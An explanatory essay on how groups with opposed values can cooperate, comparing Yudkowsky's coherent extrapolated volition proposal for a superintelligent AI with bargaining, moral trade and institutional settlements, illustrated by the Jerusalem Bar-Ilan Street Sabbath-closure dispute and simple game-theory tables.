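# Whether institutions can let groups with opposed values cooperate without extrapolated volition

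## The question and the ideas it rests on

Deep value disagreement is a conflict over what matters that remains after the parties understand each other's reasons. Religious and secular communities often disagree this way, and so do political movements with rival ideas of justice. Most cannot avoid each other, because they share a town, a state or a technology. The question is what allows them to cooperate, that is, to act together for mutual gain. Some writers look for the answer in what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Others leave people's values as they are and look to institutions such as courts, councils and citizens' assemblies.

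### A road and a youth centre

Suppose a religious and a secular community share a town. The main road runs through the religious quarter, and the people who live there want the council to close it on the Sabbath, from Friday evening to Saturday night. The secular residents want to drive on it then. They also want the council to pay for a youth centre, open on Saturdays, where teenagers can meet without religious supervision. The religious residents do not want their taxes to pay for it.

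The road part of this story closely resembles a dispute in Jerusalem. Bar-Ilan Street, about 1.2 kilometres long, links the entrance of the city to its northern neighbourhoods. It once ran along the edge of the ultra-Orthodox area. After the 1967 war, that area spread across the street and new suburbs were built to the north, so one community lived along a street that the other used to cross town. Demonstrations began in 1988 and later turned violent. In 1996 the transport minister decided to close the street during Sabbath prayers. Secular residents and politicians sued, and the Supreme Court of Israel set out the whole dispute in *Horev v. Minister of Transportation* (1997).

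Part of that quarrel was about facts, which evidence could settle. One petitioner said that a closure would force drivers to detour about nine kilometres, while the official in charge of traffic said 1.5 kilometres and two minutes. They may have had different journeys in mind, which a map could clarify. The official put Sabbath traffic at 12 per cent of the weekday volume, while the Court's president, Aharon Barak, gave 21 to 28 per cent. A neighbourhood committee counted fewer than fifty secular residents nearby, while a petitioner said there were many.

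In a disagreement of interest, each side wants a scarce thing for itself or wants someone else to carry a burden. A hospital worker who lived beside Bar-Ilan Street would have had to park about a kilometre from her home. A disabled veteran drove to his parents' house nearby every Friday and Sabbath. Neither complaint depends on whether the Sabbath is holy, and Barak suggested that special permits could address both.

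A disagreement of value is about what is worth wanting, or what people may demand of one another. Barak wrote that an observant community expects Sabbath rest in its streets as well as its homes, and he accepted that traffic through the neighbourhood seriously harmed the community. But he treated free movement as a constitutional right, and the residents' religious feelings as a public interest that could limit that right only under strict conditions. Someone who believes that God commanded the day of rest could know all the traffic figures and still reject that ranking.

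A rough way to classify a dispute is to ask what would settle it. A dispute is about facts if a traffic count would settle it, and about interests if a parking permit would. Most real disputes, including the one over the town's youth centre, don't fit neatly into one category. People disagree about whether such centres keep teenagers out of trouble. They compete for the money, which could instead repair a religious school. They also disagree about whether a council should fund a way of life that many of its taxpayers think wrong.

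Disagreements about facts, interests and values mix because each affects the others. Values influence which facts seem important. A two-minute detour is trivial to one driver and humiliating to another who thinks nobody's religion should make him take it. People's fears for their interests also become tied to their values. Many secular Jerusalemites saw the request to close Bar-Ilan Street as one more step in pushing them out of the city, which was as much a prediction as a principle. Institutions often deal with a value dispute by examining its facts. The judges struck down the minister's decision because he had not found out how many secular residents lived around the street and how the closure would affect them.

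In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, similarly distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes that stem from incompatible values. But they doubt that anyone can separate fact from opinion cleanly, because communities have their own norms about what counts as evidence. Their doubt has little force for a traffic count, but more for the claim that a youth centre "harms" the young, because the two communities would measure different things.

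In Pew Research Center's *Israel's Religiously Divided Society*, a survey from 2014 and 2015, 96 per cent of Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) favoured shutting down public transport nationwide on the Sabbath, and 94 per cent of secular Jews opposed it. Among those who call themselves traditional, who fall between the two groups, 44 per cent were in favour and 52 per cent were opposed. Broad agreement on freedom of religion has not closed the gap. The *2025 Religion and State Index*, from the advocacy group Hiddush, reported that 83 per cent of Israeli Jews support freedom of religion, and that 73 per cent call the divide between ultra-Orthodox and secular Jews the country's deepest social conflict.

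### Three grades of cooperation

The most basic way such groups can cooperate is by not fighting, which requires only that each side prefer calm to conflict. In the town, not fighting means that nobody throws stones at cars or races past a service to annoy the worshippers.

Keeping common rules requires more. The communities must agree on hours for the road, obey them even when they are inconvenient, and accept someone's interpretation of them when their meaning is unclear. Joint projects require still more, because both communities must put money or effort into something whose purpose they accept. The town would find it easy to cooperate on a bypass but very hard to share a school.

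A place can reach one grade and miss the next, so asking whether groups cooperate is usually too coarse. Cooperation failed at the lowest grade in Bnei Brak, a mostly ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) city near Tel Aviv, where a state housing scheme had recently brought Haredi and secular buyers into one new neighbourhood. In August 2026 Haredi residents put a fence across a road there, and police removed it. A week later, just before the Sabbath, a driver blocked the access road with large metal dumpsters. He said the municipality had told him to, which it denied. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Bnei Brak road blocked with large waste dumpsters in protestor before Shabbat*, secular residents called the police and said they were trapped. The police replied that there was another way in, and accused some secular drivers of deliberate provocation.

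Jerusalem attempted all three grades at once. The minister appointed a committee in 1996, at the judges' suggestion, to seek a "social covenant" between religious and secular people. Seven of its eight members proposed a standing council of 23 public figures to continue the discussions. No covenant was reached, though the city did get a rule about one street.

### Gains, fallbacks and temptations

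A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and none worse off. Suppose that many of the cars in the religious quarter on Saturday morning are only passing through, and that a ring road would take them just as quickly. If the council puts up a sign directing them there, the quarter gets a quieter morning and no driver is worse off. Closing the road all day would not be a Pareto improvement, because secular drivers would be worse off. The council could instead close the road only during prayers and also pay for the youth centre. This package would be a Pareto improvement if the religious residents value the quiet more than they mind the centre, and the secular residents value the centre more than the lost hours of driving.

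The phrase "by its own values" allows the two sides to gain from the same deal without agreeing on why it is good. It also makes the test harder to pass. If religious residents count Sabbath-breaking by teenagers anywhere in town as a loss, fewer packages will qualify. The secular side as a whole may also gain while one of its members, the nurse who lives on the road, loses. In Jerusalem, the traffic official argued that one person's heavier burden did not make the overall balance unreasonable, but his minister still lost the case because of the secular residents around the street.

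Whether a deal is an improvement depends on what would happen without it. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. If the road stays open by default and the centre gets no money, the religious residents need a deal about the road more urgently than the drivers do. If a religious majority on the council can close the road by itself, the drivers need the deal more urgently, although nobody's values have changed.

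Groups therefore fight over the default as well as the deal. While the Jerusalem committee deliberated, an interim order kept Bar-Ilan Street open. The state and the religious petitioners asked the judges to lift the order, and the secular petitioners asked them to keep it. With the street open, the secular side lost very little by waiting. In Bnei Brak the default changed within days, so any later bargaining there starts with the road closed. At the end of August the police said that nobody had made a legal decision to close the road, and told both sides to go to court. On 5 September the Russian-language outlet NEWSru.co.il reported in *Полиция разрешила муниципалитету Бней-Брака перекрывать движение в новом районе по субботам* (2026) that the police had allowed the municipality to stop Saturday traffic in a new neighbourhood where secular people also live.

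Two sides may miss a deal that would benefit both, and the remedy depends on why they miss it. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other. Suppose the town has accepted a street closure during prayers, but the hours shift with the sunset. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if drivers and worshippers follow the same timetable, and 0 if they follow different ones, because cars then meet crowds of pedestrians. Once everybody knows the timetable, nobody gains by ignoring it, so a clear announcement is enough. Jerusalem's eventual arrangement relied partly on such announcements. JTA's *Jerusalem street to close during Sabbath prayer times* described a plan with electronic signs and no police barricades.

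Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does. Suppose the deal is that secular residents don't drive on the road during prayers and religious residents don't block it at other times. In each cell below, the first number is the religious residents' payoff and the second is the secular residents' payoff.

| | Secular residents keep the deal | Secular residents break it |
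|---|---|---|
| **Religious residents keep the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Religious residents break it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Blocking the road all day gets the religious residents 5 instead of 3 if the drivers keep their word, and 1 instead of 0 if the drivers break it. The drivers face the same choice, so both sides break the deal and get 1 each. Moving to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, but neither side can bring it about alone. Taking turns at cheating is also worse than keeping the deal, since it averages 2.5 each.

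Nothing in the table depends on selfishness. The 5 may stand for a whole day of holy quiet, which a devout person wants for the sake of God and the neighbours. The dilemma can remain even when both sides are sincere. Repetition can change it if the communities care enough about future weeks, because a community that cheats this week may suffer for it the next.

### Four jobs for an institution

A settlement is an agreement between groups, plus the institutions that uphold it. Those institutions have four jobs, and the Jerusalem case shows how they can fail at each one.

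Before opposed groups can make a deal, someone has to find one. During the hearings, one judge proposed closing Bar-Ilan Street during prayers in exchange for reopening Yam Suf Street, which the city had already closed on the Sabbath. His colleagues took up the idea, but the mayor refused, saying that the two streets had no traffic connection. That was true but not very relevant, since the swap could have worked because each side cared about one of the streets. However, a traffic authority looks for traffic reasons, and the judges held that they too could link the streets only in a compromise, not in a ruling.

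The parties also have to divide the gain. One religious association wanted the street closed for the whole Sabbath, and the secular petitioners wanted no closure at all. The minister's plan closed it for an hour and three quarters at each end of the day and four hours on Saturday morning, or seven and a half hours out of roughly twenty-five. Both sides might also have preferred many other timetables to continued street fighting. But switching from one of these timetables to another would benefit one side at the other's expense, so the idea of a Pareto improvement doesn't help in choosing among them.

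Somebody must then check compliance, which is impossible when the people who drafted a promise disagree about what it means. Five committee members backed the closure on condition that arrangements be made for the secular public "within the framework of the current status quo". Some of them took this to mean taxis or other organised transport on the Sabbath, while another thought it meant only that people could keep driving their own cars. The minister called the condition vague and dropped it.

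The last idea is enforcement. Barak made the closure conditional. Bar-Ilan Street had to reopen if the alternative route closed, and the burden on drivers would become excessive if violence kept them away during the permitted hours. A side that overreached would therefore risk its own gain. In the table, a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the deal makes keeping it the better choice in every case, because the penalty reduces the 5 to below 3 and the 1 to below 0.

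In discussing collective efforts to make AI safe, Leibo and colleagues describe two of these difficulties under other names. In a start-up problem, a promising plan never begins because the parties cannot agree on a path or each fears that the others will not join. In a free-rider problem, a plan that has begun decays because some people benefit without contributing. An institution that is good at bringing people together may do little about free riding if it cannot monitor or punish anyone.

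The Jerusalem settlement took effect in May 1997, with the street closed at prayer times and alternative routes for secular drivers. JTA's *High court upholds decision to shut street at prayer times* reported that the street was quiet that week. One week is weak evidence, and the judges had advised the secular petitioners to wait four weeks before deciding whether to sue again.

### Extrapolated volition and its rivals

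All of this takes the two communities' wishes as given. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) started with a plainly mistaken wish. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Extrapolated volition applies the same idea to the whole person, and is what someone would want after an idealised gain in knowledge, reasoning and reflection. Yudkowsky proposed it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any human, which would act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because the essay conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a picture of a good place to live. In 2025,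 Leibo and colleagues still took it as a leading example of the view they opposed.

There are four competing positions on how groups like the town's should settle their affairs. Supporters of extrapolation think that much of the present conflict comes from ignorance and unfinished thought, and that a settlement should follow the wishes the groups would share if they knew more and had thought things through. Supporters of bargaining take the groups' wishes as they are and look for a package that each group prefers to its disagreement point, such as quiet prayers in return for a youth centre. Supporters of separation or shared rules, including Leibo and colleagues, want each community to run its own affairs where it can and obey common rules where it cannot, whatever its reasons for obeying. Supporters of deliberation want the actual residents to meet under structured conditions, listen to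 each other, and revise or combine their wishes themselves.

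## Extrapolated volition as common ground

If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, a friend who hands him box A has obeyed him without helping him. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent AI could fail all of humanity in the same way by granting people's stated wishes, and could do worse by following a few moral principles its programmers happened to like. He wanted the AI to protect people and their future, leave room for moral progress, and keep humanity in charge of its own destiny. He also wanted rival groups to have no reason to fight over the AI's first instructions, which makes his theory relevant to groups with opposed values. These instructions, which he called the initial dynamic, would tell the AI how to work out what humanity wants, and humanity's answer could then replace them.

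### How the extrapolation works

Yudkowsky's definition of humanity's coherent extrapolated volition begins with what we would wish if we "knew more", which covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. A driver in the town who refuses the ring road because she wrongly thinks it is slower makes the same kind of mistake.

The "thought faster" clause deals with poor reasoning. Someone might want to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, but after another week's thought would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also included thinking smarter under this clause.

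The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", goes further than correcting mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated less, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that the killing is part of Fred's decision but not of his volition. The extrapolation uses Fred's own ideals to determine which of his conflicting motives to favor.

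Yudkowsky included the clause "had grown up farther together" because people don't form their wishes alone. He wanted the AI to estimate how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than predict what each person would become in isolation. This may be the most important clause for the town, since the residents' imagined future selves would have spent many more years together. He admitted that nobody could predict such interaction in detail, and wanted the AI to rely only on the parts it could predict.

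The remaining clauses cover what the AI does with the results. It may act on wishes that "cohere rather than interfere", but it leaves the options open where people's paths diverge because humanity has not yet made some large decision. It must also extrapolate people in the way they would wish, so it checks whether Fred wants his hatred to count before working out what follows from it. Finally, people's extrapolated wishes can lead to the whole procedure being rewritten, or replaced with something that is not an AI.

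### When the AI may act

Two of Yudkowsky's three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can predict his choice more precisely. Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wishes are muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant at finding box A empty.

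Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The wish for box B is at a short distance, because Fred would agree as soon as he heard the reason. The wish to spare Steve is at a medium distance, where a person needs long education and argument before the conclusion seems obvious. At a long distance, the present Fred would find the wish incomprehensible, not just annoying.

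Yudkowsky thought people helping other people should stay at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Under this rule, the town's mayor could not justify closing the road by saying that secular residents would want it closed if they were wiser. Only a machine that predicts people far better than other people can should go beyond short distance.

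Coherence is strong agreement among extrapolated wishes that have little muddle or spread, with no strong disagreement. It grows with the number of people who agree, the strength of their feelings, and how settled their philosophy is, so it differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent.

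The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because ruling out a narrow set of futures closes off far fewer possibilities than steering humanity into one. As distance and spread grow, the case for bringing something about weakens much faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

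If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. He would let the designers try a few other plausible definitions of "want", but not force an answer out of any of them. He later explained that by "coherent" he meant that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that fit together, without assuming that any do.

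### The programmers' parable

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that they would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as careless academics might fill it with smiley faces. He then considered a harder case, in which the programmers are brilliant and cautious. They still have al-Qaeda's morals and would reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men. But they are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake, and of building something that horrifies later Muslim scholars.

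One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence. He asks what advice would keep even that man from ruining the future of Islam, and says they should follow it themselves, since they are sinners too. A colleague suggests telling the man to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. Another replies that an atheist would never do that, and that they need advice general enough to rescue people from deep errors, including errors they are unknowingly making themselves. They could persuade the atheist by pointing out that he would want them to follow the same advice. Someone objects that such a man would only build an AI to crush Islam. The reply is that they have to imagine him as exceptionally careful, because otherwise his AI would fill the solar system with American music videos.

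Yudkowsky then considers the atheist's position. He asks what advice he would give the terrorists if they honestly wanted to avoid a disaster, and resolves to follow it himself. He thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together with humanity. They would fear that even this Eliezer would keep too many of his old mistakes, so they would tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Islam. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also want him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everyone to accept Islam. He imagines both sides having no strong view on long-distance volitions and leaving that choice to everybody's medium-distance wishes.

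So both sides choose to extrapolate everyone's volition, and neither has anything to gain by fighting over the starting instructions. The argument works only if programmers are morally cautious, because one who is sure of his principles will write them in. It also has to rule out special pleading. Yudkowsky's example is Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Dennis may advise on what an AI should do, but Yudkowsky deletes the adviser's name before reading the advice, so Dennis cannot recommend himself. Similarly, "build in the true religion" is useless advice to a rival who disagrees about which religion is true.

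The last premise is that neither side knows the result. If both sides knew that extrapolated humanity would be atheist, the al-Qaeda programmers would have something to fight over. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether cautious rivals would disagree about the starting point, but that "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care". He added that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. That claim needs much more support in the town's version, where each side might break the deal for the sake of its neighbours or its God.

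Not knowing the outcome can also let both sides in the parable expect to win. The terrorists accept the procedure partly because they expect to win, and the atheist may accept it for the same reason. They cannot both be right. Both can still reasonably agree, as two people can to a bet, but a programmer who came to think that educated people usually lose their faith would have only his moral caution to keep him to the deal.

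Yudkowsky saw this and preferred that the programmers not learn the outcome beforehand. He considered appointing a Last Judge, an unusually tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the theory required a Last Judge, he would advise the al-Qaeda programmers to put safeguards around the check. He wanted them "to think of Islam triumphant, and not be tempted to meddle".

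He also hesitated to let anyone see the extrapolated outcome in advance because a veto by people in the present could block the moral progress that extrapolation is meant to allow. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been horrified, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Still, if an agreement lasts only while one side misjudges its prospects, that side will have a fair complaint later, and keeping it ignorant doesn't settle whether it consented.

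### Majorities, compromise and separate volitions

The starting procedure does not guarantee a minority's rights. Yudkowsky imagined extrapolated humanity splitting into coherent blocks of 80 and 20 per cent. The larger block might vote to disenfranchise the smaller, or to make sure that its members grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance. If he wrote ten inalienable rights into the AI, he expected to get at least three of them wrong. He also thought that the al-Qaeda programmers would rightly object, since choosing humanity's rights for it would be a way of taking over the world. The AI's programmers could switch it off before its final release, but they could not steer it. A minority would have to rely on his guess that humanity would add its own bill of rights.

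Yudkowsky thought that giving every person an AI that follows that person's own extrapolated wishes might be a good eventual outcome, but that it would be a bad way to start. Somebody would have to decide at the outset who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and nobody could correct those rules later, because no single person's volition could rewrite them for everyone. A collective procedure could still choose to separate people later, but people who were already separated could not choose to go back.

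Yudkowsky's hardest example was infants. A six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated the infant alone might turn it into something else. One correspondent objected that he wanted minorities to have rights only over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that building this into the AI would still mean choosing libertarianism for humanity. The town's youth centre raises a similar problem, because letting each community run its own affairs does not settle whether the community or a religious teenager decides how the teenager spends Saturday.

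He also changed his mind about compromise. The rules on coherence and influence, which give weight to strong minorities and favour "no", resemble a political settlement, and within two days of writing them he decided that they probably did not belong in the starting procedure. If every change to the rules requires a compromise, then so does any attempt to stop requiring compromises, and a bad first design could become almost impossible to escape. He wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite everything at once. That is what he meant by calling the essay obsolete. He kept the idea of extrapolating humanity, but made the rules most likely to reassure a religious minority part of a description of a place where people might later want to live.

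### The proposal after 2004

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He retold the parable with a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would welcome a compromise such as schooling girls for only some years, but both might accept humanity's extrapolated volition, because each thinks better-informed people would agree with their side. Bostrom made each side's confidence in winning explicit and said less about caution.

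Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. By then he no longer recommended it for anyone's first advanced AI, because he thought it was far too hard to get right. He proposed that a project first build a more limited AI for a specific task that removes the immediate danger. He thought everyone could agree in advance to try extrapolated volition after that.

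In the same entry he borrowed the "parliamentary model", which Bostrom had devised for people unsure which moral theory is true. Each view gets a share of influence, and its representatives can use most of it on the questions they care about most. Even a few people who care strongly about animals could then protect them, since hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them. This brings back bargaining, but between extrapolated people.

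It also brings back the disagreement point, as the researcher Thomas Cederborg noticed. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. Count a good future as +1, hell as −100 and an empty future as 0. If the other 99 per cent all want the same good future, the lottery is worth this much to each of them:

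0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be slightly better off with nothing than with the lottery, so the 1 per cent could demand the entire future in exchange for not risking it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the lottery as a starting point. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw, possibly himself included, was not smart enough to implement the proposal.

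He also returned to his worry about a selfish majority and proposed a check. The AI would first extrapolate everybody. It would then extrapolate only the people who had contributed to building it, and let them approve or reject the result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that version too, the AI would shut down. This protects decent contributors from a cruel majority, but it weakens the argument of the parable, because the veto gives rival groups a reason to fight over who contributes.

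On LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion takes place, Cederborg published further criticism in 2025 and Roger Dearnaley proposed an alternative based on evolutionary psychology. Defenders have mostly kept extrapolated volition as a long-run standard of fairness rather than something to build soon. The boldest recent defence is *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, published in April 2026 by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. He argued that even one dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably produce a world of flourishing people. He thought much of what dictators do comes from the demands of staying in power, and would stop if they no longer had to fight for it. He granted that people might diverge radically as they reflected. He still wanted broad representation, largely because it would discourage arms races.

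If Habryka is right, rivals have less to fight over, but for a very different reason from Yudkowsky's. They could know whose wishes would win and still prefer that to a disastrous race. A commenter objected that religious zealots who want some people to burn in hell might keep that wish after they stopped believing in God, if it had become part of their idea of a just world. Habryka replied that few people would keep such a view once they knew everything, and put his confidence in Putin's case at over 90 per cent. He offered no data for that figure, but he suggested a survey on whether people would prefer to believe false things, and granted that his case would be harder to make if that preference survived reflection. A critical post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, followed in May.

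### What the rivals agree on

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) rejected both the parable and the proposal. They thought extrapolated volition treats every moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thinking, or impulses that people's better selves would disown. In the parable as they read it, the fundamentalists and the atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they agree on one extrapolated volition for all humankind. They preferred to explain how societies hold together when no hidden agreement exists.

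This misreads the parable. The programmers agree on a procedure, but they never learn its result and they expect different ones. Yudkowsky also allowed that there might be no coherent result. He makes the same point in his Arbital entry with two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron, one saying 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, and a number halfway between would satisfy neither of them. But both might agree to build in rules for weighing evidence and let the AI work out the mass.

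The comparison helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the two scientists already share a method. Leibo and colleagues also deny that there is a single correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts, and this part of their objection still holds, because the programmers have to agree on what counts as knowing more. Yudkowsky answered that nobody needs to build in a scripture, because if it really is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would come to accept it. That should satisfy a believer who thinks evidence and argument lead to faith, but it offers much less to one who thinks faith comes by grace or obedience and has no reason to expect a faster, better-informed mind to have more of it.

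Yudkowsky had a reply that does not depend on a shared method. Even if Alice expects her extrapolated wishes to clash with Bob's, she has no argument that would persuade Carol to have the AI follow Alice's wishes instead of Bob's, unless Carol's happen to be closer to Alice's. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is then a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out.

A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that giving all living people equal weight stands out so clearly. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist could propose including everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. If the purpose is to prevent a fight, the commenter suggested, it would be natural to give each of them enough that they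 have no incentive to defect. That amount depends on what each could get without an agreement, and a group able to build the AI alone could get a great deal.

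## Bargaining over the values groups hold now

Two groups can strike a bargain without knowing what either would want after long reflection. Supporters of bargaining even see some advantage in disagreement, because if everyone in the town cared equally about the Sabbath road and the youth centre, neither community could easily give up one in return for the other.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the economics of exchange to people with different moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty abroad, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria offers to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul is willing because the deal would send several hundred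 dollars a year to the poor. Victoria wouldn't give that much for the poor alone, but the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

Direct opponents can also trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, and both think well of Oxfam, so both would rather it got the $2,000. The deal can still work if they disagree about some facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each will see the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own cause. They should still prefer Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own cause.

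Ord defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc gave a narrower definition, which requires each side to care how the other behaves. By his definition, a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts to keep their own holy days are making an ordinary trade, because neither cares what the other does on those days. In the town, residents who only want a quiet street will be easier to bargain with than residents who want their neighbours to stop driving.

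### Two kinds of trust

Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, so she needs some confidence that he will do as he promised, which Ord called factual trust. He suggested familiar ways to support it, such as showing each other receipts, ending the deal if either cheats, or putting money in escrow that either would forfeit for a breach. He also thought that someone with a strict moral rule against lying and breaking promises would be a better trading partner. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may think it right to cheat if nobody will find out. A religious community that treats its vows as binding may therefore be a more attractive partner, at least until circumstances give it a strong reason to break those vows.

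Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria has to believe that Paul wasn't going to give up meat anyway, and Paul has to believe that she wasn't going to make her donations anyway. Receipts can't prove either, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Ord thought the problem was smallest in deals that last about a year between people who know each other's character.

In his blog post *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), Jeff Kaufman noted that ordinary trade rarely raises this problem, because nobody suspects that a shop would otherwise have given the milk away. The exceptions are mostly extortion. Suppose your neighbour offers, for a fee, not to build a second storey that would block your view of the sea. If he wants the storey, but less than you want the view, you both gain from the deal. If he drew up the plans only to get your money, you lose and he gives up nothing.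 You can't easily tell which is true. Kaufman worried that in a busy market for vegetarianism, people might eat meat only so that they could sell a promise to stop.

Ord accepted that such incentives could use up much of the gain, but he doubted that they would leave things worse than before, since people would stop making offers they thought did harm. That argument is reasonable for people who can stop trading, but less reassuring for worshippers who live beside a road. If secular residents learn that the quarter will pay for quiet, some may start driving through it on Saturdays.

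Few people have tried moral trade on a large scale. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters in closely fought states swap votes with Al Gore supporters in safe states. A federal appeals court later held that honest swaps without payment were lawful. A site called Repledge, planned for 2012, would have matched donations to the two main parties and sent the money to charity instead, but it never completed a trade. Ord suspected that unresolved legal questions stopped it, while Pelc blamed a lack of funds.

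Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans on whether they would accept a trade like Rebecca and Christopher's. In his first survey, 86 per cent accepted one between Democrats and Republicans, and 73 per cent accepted one between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83 per cent of a new sample of Democrats and Republicans still accepted the partisan trade. But nobody had to give up real money, and in the first survey people could choose the charity that would benefit. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates, with 78 per cent accepting against 88 per cent. Atheists were more willing than believers in the second survey, and believers were less willing the more religion mattered to them.

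Pelc concluded that practical worries outweighed principled ones, but the difference was much smaller for abortion. Of the 1,122 people who considered the abortion trade, 256 said their main concern was that the other person might not keep the deal. Another 329 said either that they would betray their beliefs or that people shouldn't make deals about such beliefs.

He also thought that polarisation leaves less to trade. A vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can easily help each other, because neither cares much about the other's cause. When diet, religion and technology all become matters of party loyalty, such pairs are harder to find. An abstract of the study, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may itself make people more tolerant of their opponents, but that effect was not statistically significant in the draft.

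### The town's bargain in numbers

Suppose each community can put a monetary value on the road closure and the youth centre, compared with an open road and no centre.

| | Religious residents | Secular residents |
|---|---|---|
| **Close the road during prayers** | +6 | −2 |
| **Build the youth centre** | −1 | +5 |
| **Do both** | +5 | +3 |

If each community has a veto, neither measure can pass alone, because one side would lose by it. Both sides gain from the package.

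The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among possible deals in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, as long as neither side falls below it. If the religious side gets *r* and the secular side gets *s*, and they would get *a* and *b* without a deal, the solution maximises

(*r* − *a*) × (*s* − *b*)

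Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never chooses an outcome when another available one would be better for both sides. It treats sides in identical positions identically. Its choice doesn't depend on the units in which either side measures its gains, and it stays the same if an option the rule would not have chosen is removed.

Without a deal, both communities get 0, so the product of their gains from the package is 5 × 3 = 15. A lottery doesn't improve on this. For example, an even chance of the package or the closure alone would give the religious residents 5.5 and the secular residents 0.5 on average, for a product of 2.75. The package is therefore the Nash solution if the communities can't pay each other. If they can, the solution has the religious side pay 1, which leaves each side with 4 and raises the product to 16.

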